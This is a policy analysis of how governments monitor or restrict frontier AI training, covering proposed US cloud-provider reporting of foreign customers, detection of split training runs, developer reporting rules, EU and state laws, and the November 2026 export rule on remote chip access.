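Heim and colleagues found the last case somewhat reassuring. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the one before, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten suitable providers to hide the next. They doubted that anyone could find so many, let alone use them unnoticed. But their argument applies only to very large jumps in compute. It doesn't cover a developer that wants to exceed the threshold by half, and it weakens if the government leaves the threshold unchanged while the number of large providers grows.

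A developer can also split a run between providers so that each hosts only a share of it. A tenth of 10²⁶ operations takes 5,000 H100s about 58 days, and more companies can supply 5,000 chips than 50,000. The developer would still have to coordinate the work over slower connections, although newer training methods have made that easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes runs spread across several clusters from runs on computers contributed by a community of volunteers. Pooling cloud companies' records could expose the first kind, but volunteers' machines would not appear in those records.

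GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* (Heim and Egan, 2023) proposed monitoring customers below the threshold for signs that they had split up a training run. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes a fuller method. Providers would tell one another, or a central body, about any possible training job that used more than a much lower amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ operations if the threshold is 10²⁶. The reports would use customer identifiers instead of legal names. A program would add up each customer's successive jobs, and its simultaneous jobs if they exchanged enough data to be parts of one run.

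Seferis and Fist would also check the rate of computation, with a limit so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model, which by then would be out of date. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years takes about 2,700 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, so the limit would flag any customer with more than that. They accepted that this would include many innocent customers, but preferred unnecessary inspections to a missed training run.

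The program can add up only the jobs that share a customer identifier, so pooling would work well against a company that used its own name everywhere but badly against one that rented through several others. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to assume that a cloud company's many customers may all be working for one actor, but a provider can hardly run a business on that assumption. Seferis and Fist note that their method also fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. They tested the method by reasoning through scenarios, not on real cloud records.

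Under the proposed rule, providers would report only runs that met the trigger, so Commerce would never receive reports on the smaller pieces of a split run. To pool them, Commerce would have to set a lower reporting threshold, require every provider to measure compute in the same way and give each customer one identifier across all providers. Renting enough compute for 10²⁴ operations costs only about $1.4 million to $2.1 million, so a threshold at that level would cover many ordinary businesses.

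Antitrust law is the other obstacle. Competing cloud companies that exchanged records of their largest customers' use could also learn which customers to pursue and what to charge them. Sending the records to a government office that does not pass them on would avoid most of that risk. If providers had to compare records directly, they would want advance approval from the Justice Department or an exemption from Congress.

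### Taking the customer's word

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed the much simpler solution of having foreign customers certify whether their models met Commerce's technical conditions. A provider that relied on a customer's answer would have fulfilled its duty. Otherwise, the coalition argued, cautious providers would have to report every foreign customer that used AI.

Asking developers about their own training runs is a useful way to gain visibility. An honest developer can report how much compute it has used, including for reinforcement learning and for any earlier model it started from, far more precisely than its provider could estimate. It can also state its plans before the run begins. Developers have little reason to lie if the only consequence is a report to the government, but they have a strong reason if they expect to lose access to the chips.

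Certification does almost nothing to deter misuse, because a hacking group that has already given a false name will readily sign a false certification. The signature might help a provider end the contract later, but only after something else had exposed the lie.

If a signed form always gave the provider legal protection, it would undo the knowledge standard, because a company could lease out 50,000 chips, file the customer's denial and ask nothing more. Elsewhere in its comments, the coalition cited a better model from American broadcasting rules, which let video distributors rely on certifications from programme suppliers unless the distributors know or should know that a certification is false.

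A cloud rule could apply the same principle using Seferis and Fist's method. If a customer declares that it is training a model, the provider accepts the answer, because few customers would invite scrutiny by falsely claiming to train one. If the customer denies it, the provider checks the denial against the size, speed and networking of the job and refers any mismatch for inspection. Honest developers would only have to fill in a form, and providers would need little more than the records they already keep.

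## Reporting the run: what government learns, when, and about whom

Section 7.308 of the proposed rule would require a provider to tell the Commerce Department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer is training a reportable model. Officials would usually hear about a planned run before it ended. They would learn who was training the model and on what scale, but not what the model could do, and they would have little power to act on the information. The reports would not cover American developers, who do most of the world's known frontier training.

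### What a report would contain

Part of each report would identify the customer. It repeats most of what the provider collects when it opens an account, including payment details and a log of IP addresses. It adds the "ultimate beneficial owner", the person at the top of any chain of companies, and the place from which the customer requested the training. The rest describes the training run:

- the estimated number of operations;
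- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- the policies for storing the trained model's weights (the parameters it has learned) and controlling access to them;
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to model weights or source code.

The Bureau of Industry and Security may not have settled on this list. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau mentions only the customer's details and the existence of a training run, which is close to the minimum in Biden's order, and invites suggestions for more. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gave the same shorter list in its summary of the proposal.

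A provider could complete much of the form from its own records. The contract shows the chips and the dates, and the chip-hours give a rough count of operations. The security questions are harder to answer. The text does not specify whose practices it means, but the weights normally belong to the customer, and a cloud company can't know whether a foreign developer had a break-in three years ago. The provider would still have to certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete", and a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison. A careful provider would probably send the questions to the customer and file the answers, leaving the government dependent on the developer's word, which advocates of cloud reports wanted to avoid.

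The security questions are still worth asking, especially for deterring misuse. A hacking group that could never afford to train a frontier model might steal one. Officials who knew that a laboratory had lost model weights before could warn it or watch for the stolen model.

For officials trying to monitor frontier AI training, the form's worst omission is any test of dangerous capabilities. Nobody would have to check whether the model could find software vulnerabilities or write exploits, even though a model falls under the rule because of its potential to help hackers. The form also omits the data centre's location, the model's purpose, the developer's release plans and any earlier model it builds on. Without knowing about the earlier model, officials could mistake a run like the one that made GLM-5.3 better at hacking for a routine update.

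### Which deals count

Four worked examples in the rule show which deals a provider would have to report. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's servers, and the planned model meets the technical conditions.

In another example, an American company buys a stake in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own servers. The company must file a report if it has reason to believe that the developer will spend the credits on a reportable model. Cloud companies have financed AI developers with credits before, and without this example they could have argued that such a deal was not a rental.

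In the other two examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client. In one, the run becomes reportable partway through, and the 15 days would start when the company learned of the change. In the other, the machines are in a building owned by a third company. The company doing the training must report the run, but the building's owner need not. The example does not cover a foreign developer that installs its own chips in the same building. Probably nobody would report that run, since the building's owner has no duty to report and the developer is not an American provider.

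The rule is less clear about how early a deal becomes reportable. It defines a transaction as a transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", which could include an offer that the customer later turns down. But the deadline runs from a transaction "occurring", which suggests a signed agreement. The bureau also asked the public for red flags that would create a presumption that a customer was training such a model. A short list of them would have helped providers more than the examples do, because in every example the provider already knows, or has reason to believe, what its customer is training.

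### A 58-day run on the calendar

At 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 H100 chips take 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the same number of Blackwell chips take 23. The table counts days from the start of training, which is day 0. It assumes that companies file on the last permitted day and that officials send questions on the day a report arrives, after which the provider has 15 days to answer.

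| Situation | Report reaches Commerce | Answers to questions | Training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider signs the deal 60 days before training | 45 days before the start | 30 days before the start | Day 58 |
| Provider signs the deal on day 0 | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 58 |
| Foreign reseller signs the deal on day 0 | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 58 |
| Provider first learns of the training on day 45 | Day 60 | Day 75 | Day 58 |
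| Provider signs on day 0, Blackwell chips | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 23 |
| Foreign reseller signs on day 0, Blackwell chips | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 23 |

The first row is probably the most typical of frontier training, because a customer can seldom get 50,000 chips on one network at short notice. In that case, officials would know about the run before it began. If the customer signs and starts on the same day, a direct report arrives about a quarter of the way through the 58-day run and a reseller's about halfway. If Commerce took two weeks to read a reseller's report and write its questions, the answers would be due on day 59, the day after training ended.

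Reports from resellers take longer because they pass through two companies. The reseller has 15 days to report to the American provider, which must file with Commerce within 30 days of the deal, even if the reseller discovers the training much later. A provider could therefore miss its deadline before it hears about the training. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the government would have no direct way to enforce the identity checks on foreign resellers. It would have no direct way to enforce the training reports either. If a reseller failed to report, the American provider would have to ask for evidence that it had fixed the problem, and suspend the reseller if it had not.

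Late discovery is a bigger danger than slow reporting. A provider that discovers what its customer is doing after day 43 could meet its deadline and still be telling officials about a finished model. Providers would have to describe the tools they use to detect training runs in their yearly certifications, so Commerce could at least see which companies were making little effort to detect them. But a provider that Commerce had exempted from the identity checks would not have to file that description.

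The reporting duty also applies to deals rather than to training runs. A year's lease on 50,000 H100s could cover about six 58-day runs, but the provider might file only one report, when it signs the lease, before anyone knows what the customer will train later in the year. The provider would have to correct that report only if it was inaccurate when filed. The rule covers changes that make an ordinary deal reportable, but not changes to a deal that is already reportable, so a customer could double the size of its planned model without clearly triggering a new report. To get early warning, Commerce would have needed a report for each run and an update whenever the plans changed substantially.

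### What officials could do next

After receiving a report, the bureau could question the provider or reseller, though not the developer, about anything that raised national security concerns. It could ask for the results of capability tests, but a provider rarely has them.

Commerce could also assess the provider's compliance and recommend measures to reduce the risk of a foreign person using its servers to train such a model. The provider could ignore a recommendation, though Commerce could count that against it when deciding which companies to assess again.

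Special measures could cut off the customer, but they require evidence of malicious cyber activity, and training a model does not compromise anyone's computer, however capable the model turns out to be. Even with such evidence, providers would not have to act for 180 days, and the run would be over by then.

The closest thing to a power to stop a training run is a provision in the compliance section that lets Commerce, after assessing a provider, review one of its transactions under the department's procedures for technology supply chains. Those procedures rest on Trump's Executive Order 13873 of 2019 and allow the Secretary to block a deal. They cover equipment and services that companies tied to foreign adversaries supply to Americans, so they are poorly suited to cloud rentals, in which the American company is the supplier. Officials might find a way to use them against a Chinese customer,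 but could hardly do so against a French or Japanese developer whose model merely looked dangerous.

The rule therefore gives officials no clear power to halt a risky run by a developer with no link to hacking. That is defensible if the rule is meant to keep officials informed, because they could still contact the developer, alert other agencies or help defenders prepare for a model that was good at finding vulnerabilities. But they would have to choose among those steps without knowing whether the model had that ability, unless the developer volunteered the information.

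### Runs that nobody would report

The duty covers foreign persons who use American providers or their foreign resellers. Most frontier training happens elsewhere.

| Who trains the model, and on whose machines | Would Commerce receive a report? |
|---|---|
| Foreign company renting from an American provider | Yes, if the model meets the trigger |
| Foreign company renting from a foreign reseller of an American provider | Yes, through the provider |
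| Foreign company renting from an American provider's foreign subsidiary | No, unless the subsidiary counts as a reseller |
| American subsidiary of a foreign company, renting from an American provider | Only if it acts for a foreign person, such as its parent |
| Foreign company using a foreign cloud or its own data centre | No |
| American company using rented machines or its own | No, unless it trains the model for a foreign client |

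The bureau deliberately excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers after commenters objected to covering them. A cloud company could therefore sign contracts for its European or Asian data centres through a local subsidiary and not report training runs there to Commerce. But if the subsidiary held a reseller account with its parent, the parent would have to collect and forward the subsidiary's reports.

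Foreign ownership of the customer creates a similar gap, because a company organised under American law is a United States person no matter who owns it. The words "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" would cover a Delaware subsidiary that trained a model for its parent in Beijing, but the provider would have to know about the arrangement.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give a rough idea of how much frontier training the reports could reveal. Six leading models released between May 2025 and January 2026 (Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, GPT-5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) took about 7.4 × 10²⁶ operations in total to train. The three Chinese models account for 2.5 × 10²⁵ of those, or about 3 percent. The reports would cover even that share only if all three developers rented from American providers and Commerce set the reporting threshold low enough to include them.

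The visible share falls to zero at the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 10²⁵ it is 2 percent, all from Qwen3-Max, whose developer, Alibaba, runs its own large cloud business. The sample is small and several of the estimates are speculative, but the estimates would have to be wrong by far more than a factor of two to change the conclusion.

The limited figures for 2026 don't suggest that the foreign share has grown much. Z.ai's GLM-5 took less than half as many operations to train as Qwen3-Max, while American developers have moved into much larger data centres.

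The reports could be more valuable than a share of compute suggests, though. American officials can call Anthropic or xAI and read about their new models in the news, but they have far fewer ways to learn about an unfamiliar laboratory abroad. One report of a very large run by a company that nobody in Washington had heard of could justify the whole system, although no such company is publicly known so far.

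### The proposal for American developers

Commerce tried to fill the largest gap with a separate rule, proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, that would have required American developers to report on themselves every three months. The proposal carried out the part of Biden's order that relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president gather information from industries that matter to national defence.

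A developer would have to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. Anyone who acquired, built or held a computing cluster would also have to notify the bureau if the cluster had a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. Biden's interim threshold for network speed had been 100 gigabits per second.

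The bureau also settled some counting questions that the cloud proposal left open. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The theoretical maximum excludes "sparsity", a feature that lets chips skip some zeros and lets their makers advertise twice the speed. The definition of training expressly includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods of post-training. The bureau still did not specify a numerical precision.

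Developers would file notices in the middle of January, April, July and October. The bureau would reply with questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover its training plans, its security, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The proposal mentions tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself. The answers would have given officials the capability information that the cloud reports lacked.

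Officials would also have received the information earlier in most cases. Suppose a 58-day run starts on 1 March and the developer has planned it by mid-January. The bureau gets a notice on 15 January, 45 days before training starts, and can have detailed answers by 14 February. However, a developer that decided on 16 January to start the same run on 1 February would not have to notify the bureau until 15 April, about two weeks after training ended. Companies seldom decide on a run costing more than $100 million that quickly.

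The reporting burden would have been small. The bureau thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them rich, and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It would have kept their answers confidential. It had already tried this approach once, with a mandatory survey that it sent to developers on 26 January 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal.

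As with the cloud rule, the legal basis shaped the stated purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement connected the reports with safety, reliability, resistance to cyberattacks and the risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. The proposal itself gives as much space to industrial supply, an argument the Defense Production Act made necessary. Officials wanted to know whether American companies were building enough powerful models for the defence industry, and whether the government should encourage them to build more.

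Together, the two proposals would have covered American developers wherever they trained and foreign developers on American clouds, but not foreign developers with their own data centres abroad. When an American developer trained a model, the government would have relied on the developer's own notice, with no routine way to check it against the cloud provider's records, because the cloud rule concerned only foreign customers.

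Commerce never finished the developer rule either. Trump revoked the order behind it four months after Commerce published the proposal, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted implementation of the requirements that developers share safety test results.

The developer rule still has a somewhat stronger legal basis than the cloud reports. The bureau's authority to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act and an older delegation, Executive Order 13603, both cited in the proposal. Commerce could probably send developers another mandatory survey without a new presidential order, but it could not as easily require cloud companies to report their foreign customers' training.

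### Where governments get the information in 2026

The European Union has the closest equivalent to an early-warning duty. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The duty took effect in August 2025 and applies to developers in any country that offer their models in Europe. A 58-day run of 10²⁶ operations reaches 10²⁵ on about the sixth day, so the notice would be due no later than day 20. A developer that had planned the run well ahead would have to file before training began.

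The Commission also learns more than Commerce would have. Developers above the threshold must test their models for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But these powers concern the finished model, and a developer that never offers the model in Europe does not have to notify the Commission. The US government has no automatic right to see the information the Commission receives.

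American states have concentrated on safety plans, releases and accidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

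All developers above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They do not have to announce a training run, though a quarterly summary could reveal a model the public has never heard of. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that the details of enforcement will also matter outside the state, because California's choices affect how the rest of the country and other governments regulate AI.

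New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a law of the same type. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which is a notice that training has begun.

The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. Under Trump's order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers may consult the government about a model still under development, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*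 explains, so officials could hear about it before training ends. But the main review happens in the weeks before release, when the government can test the model and has little left to learn from its training plans. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The administration completed the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had not published the text by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Without the text, outsiders could not judge how much developers were expected to disclose, or how early.

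In October, Trump added a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under his director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It began by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Like the state laws, that instruction covers things that have already gone wrong.

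*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. A cloud provider could not supply that information from its billing records or power meters, because AI systems doing research look much like any other heavy use of chips.

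Governments in 2026 know much more about the leading American developers than they would have learned from the cloud rule. They know less about foreign developers. California's threshold is higher than the estimated training compute of any known Chinese model, a foreign developer has little reason to volunteer for an American review, and the European duty applies only to companies that want European customers. All these arrangements also depend on what the developer chooses or can be made to disclose. If a foreign laboratory rented American chips and told nobody, its cloud provider might be the only company able to report the run, and no law in force requires it to do so.

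## Refusing access instead of watching: the turn to export controls

The US government never made cloud companies report foreign training runs, but in November 2026 it began to restrict some of those runs. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule is meant to deny access, so it applies whether or not the customer intends an attack. Data centres still have to identify their customers to comply, but they mainly need to find out where a customer's parent company has its headquarters.

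### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used to train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those controls. Chinese companies could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but they could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, send their data over the internet and download the finished model.

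Export law left this gap because it regulates goods, software and technology, and a chip rented through the cloud stays where it is. In January 2009, the bureau issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau also took the view that a foreigner who used a program on an American server, without downloading it or receiving any code, had not received an export.

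Chinese developers used the gap. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, summarises a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

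### Metered access or a ban

Members of Congress tried to close the gap as early as July 2023. A bill called the Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act would have banned support for the remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban of this kind when they proposed their own scheme that October. Their argument runs as follows:

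1. Once a chip is in China, the United States cannot take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster.
2. A rented chip provides computing power only for as long as the provider allows. The provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any time.
3. The government can therefore restrict only the heaviest users, and adjust the limit as risks change.
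4. A ban gives up that control. Chinese customers would build their own capacity or rent it elsewhere, and American cloud and chip companies would lose business.

Egan and Heim also thought AI developers with easy access to American computing power would come to rely on American software, such as Nvidia's, and have less reason to build alternatives beyond US oversight. They still accepted refusing access in some cases, and wanted companies on the Entity List to need a licence for access above a threshold.

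Cutting off a customer's access to chips works only if it happens during the training run, because afterward the customer can download the model's weights and use them on other hardware for years. Officials can decide to cut off access in time only if the provider tells them what the customer is doing, and no American rule required providers to do so.

Supporters of a ban argue that a chip matters for the computation it performs, so a company that can rent 10,000 chips has most of what it would get by buying them. On this view, controls that stop sales but allow rentals take customers away from American chipmakers without keeping much computing power from China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He described loopholes that China had "been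 exploiting for years" and called the best American chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He did not discuss what the United States might lose by turning Chinese tenants away.

American policy on sales was less strict than Moolenaar's words suggest. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for licensing some chip exports to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States. The buyer also had to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American officials were relying on Chinese companies to check their own customers, and could inspect the results far less easily than at a cloud provider in the United States.

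### Guidance in 2025 and a bill in Congress

The Commerce Department first tried to narrow the gap by interpreting its existing powers. In May 2025, it published guidance on AI training when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing. Under the guidance, a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train a model for a party headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. A cloud provider might also need a licence to use chips it already had for such training, as might Americans who supported the work.

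But the company needed a licence only if it also knew that the model was intended for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A commercial chatbot developer in Beijing would seldom disclose such a purpose, and a data centre operator could hardly detect it from the contract and power use. The guidance therefore did not restrict most ordinary training for Chinese companies.

A companion document listed warning signs, including a customer that had bought no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, a customer that would not explain who would use the equipment, and a data centre without enough power or cooling to run it. These signs are better for detecting smuggling than for detecting chip rental, because a data centre that rents chips to a Chinese developer has the power and cooling to run them and may be open about its business.

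The Remote Access Security Act would address the legal problem directly by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that Commerce could control remote access to a chip as well as its export. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and another by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The second version went to the Senate and does not appear to have become law. The November rule is consistent with that, because it regulates the supply and use of chips abroad and does not assert a general power over remote access.

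### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Commerce issued the rule, but according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Both documents use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", following an order by President Trump.

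The central provision, section 744.24, sets a licence requirement for companies that export the chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applies if the company has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a customer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, listed as Country Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

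Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the number behind "significant". A data centre passes the limit when it provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

- an H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s;
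- a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system has a TPP of about 2,500 × 16, or 40,000, so 12 million TPP equals 300 of them.

This limit is very low compared with the interim test in Biden's order, which would have applied only to clusters of about 101,000 H100s at the same precision. It also caps how much capacity a customer can use at any moment, not for how long. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about eight months to perform the roughly 6.5 × 10²⁴ behind Z.ai's GLM-5. The limit would slow a Chinese developer that wanted to train models of that size every few months, but would not stop it from training one.

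Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily avoid the limit, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work over a network as if they were one facility. An operator can apply this test to its own sites. But if a tenant rents 200 Blackwell chips from each of two unrelated companies and connects them itself, each company may be unaware of the other.

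The law firms' summaries leave some doubt about whose use counts toward the limit. Wiley describes computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. If the limit applies to all Chinese customers combined, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over it.

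The rule covers changes of use as well as new shipments. Even if a data centre already has its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence before renting a large share of them to a Chinese company. Foreign companies also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, so a server assembled in Taiwan around controlled American chips is subject to the rule.

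Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat gives American officials leverage over chips that left their jurisdiction long ago, because a data centre that cannot get the next generation of Nvidia chips will struggle to keep its customers. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and the 2009 opinion gives data centres an obvious argument that those rentals were lawful.

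### Due diligence and reports

The bureau requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must find out whether any person or company in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through intermediaries. This is broader than the licensing test. If a Chinese fund owns 15 percent of a Malaysian start-up, that stake alone does not mean the start-up is headquartered in China, but it might help show who really wants the computing power. Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a stake that small would not by itself have made anyone a beneficial owner.

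Headquarters can be harder to determine than ownership. A company may move its registered office and senior managers from Beijing to Singapore while most of its engineers stay behind. A data centre operator will need to know which facts the bureau considers decisive to tell whether the rule covers such a company.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual customers are, because the bureau sees a higher risk that chips sent there will reach unauthorised users. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports on the transactions. The bureau would learn from these reports where chips go, but not who is training a model, how large the model is or when the training run will finish.

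### A Chinese tenant in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company with a data centre in Johor orders 4,000 Blackwell chips. It plans to lease 1,000 of them to a Singapore company that is owned by an AI developer in Beijing and will use them to train a language model.

The exporter needs a licence for two separate reasons. The chips are going to Malaysia, and the buyer is not American. The exporter also knows about the tenant, whose registration in Singapore makes no difference because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The tenant's share is 1,000 × 40,000, or 40 million TPP, more than three times the limit.

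Small changes to the example alter the result.

| Change to the example | Licence because the chips go to Malaysia? | Licence because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant rents only 250 chips | Yes | No, at 10 million TPP |
| The tenant rents 250 chips in Johor and 250 in a linked data centre | Yes | Yes, at 20 million TPP |
| The data centre belongs to an American company | No, if the exporter files its reports | Yes |
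| The tenant is a Chinese retailer that uses the chips to recommend products | Yes | No |
| The tenant is a French AI developer | Yes | No |

If the Malaysian company found its Chinese tenant only after the chips arrived, it would have to apply for the licence itself. If it concealed the tenant from the exporter, the exporter might not have broken any rules, provided it had asked reasonable questions and ignored no warning signs. American officials would then have to discover the arrangement from abroad. They could refuse the company more chips or put it on the Entity List. The bureau also says it will consider measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

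The retailer in the table illustrates a difficulty with the bureau's exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what to show users of shops and social media. The bureau sees less danger in these systems, but some of the Chinese companies that run the largest ones, including Alibaba, also train large language models. A data centre that relies on the exemption would have to know what its tenant's chips are doing, so it would again have to identify workloads without reading the customer's code. The classifiers tested by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp can separate training from inference quite well, but recommender systems also need training, so that distinction alone would not show whether the exemption applies.

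The rule avoids that problem for every other tenant. Because the bureau is concerned with both training and running advanced models, a data centre can count the chips and check where the customer is headquartered without working out which of the two the customer is doing. A licence is also required before the service starts, whereas the reports in the 2024 proposal could have arrived after training had ended.

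### Nationality as a substitute for danger

The bureau justifies the rule partly by warning that companies could use the computing power for models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. But the rule would do very little to stop hackers. The Russian officers who leased a server in Arizona in 2016 needed far less computing power than 760 H100s provide, and attackers in 2025 used AI models that other people had trained. A state hacking group could also rent 250 Blackwell chips without reaching the limit.

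Under the rule, nationality and size determine who has to apply for a licence, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 chips to train a translation model needs a licence, while a French company whose chips are already in place can train a model that excels at breaking into computers without one. Officials might consider the model's abilities when they decide on an application.

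The rule is much better designed for denying access. The 10²⁶ threshold would have missed every Chinese model with a public compute estimate. The limit of 12 million TPP covers the clusters that Chinese developers would need to train those models in a few months. Smaller customers can still rent, so the rule is not the blanket ban that Egan and Heim argued against. It adopts their idea of restricting only heavy users, but applies to every large customer from an embargoed country rather than to blacklisted companies, as they proposed.

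The new controls leave a gap inside the United States, because the bureau describes them as covering computing power "located in foreign data centers". A chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents it appears to need no licence under this rule. The dormant cloud proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer and report large training runs. Chinese developers may still avoid American data centres for fear of surveillance or a sudden cut-off, and American providers may prefer to turn them away, but the November rule does not require either.

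### The first weeks

Early reports suggest that the rule worries Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 26 November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Faisal reported that Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and one person said the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

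These forecasts came from unnamed people one week after the rule took effect. Moonshot's estimate also depends on a complete loss of access, but the rule still allows small rentals and the bureau can grant licences. The missed November date is poor evidence of the rule's effect, because data centres could keep serving existing tenants while they applied. One of the unnamed people attributed that delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes simultaneous pressure from the US government and American AI companies, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

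On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. If that is right, export controls may push Chinese developers towards methods that need less computing power, and limits on chips would then restrict them less.

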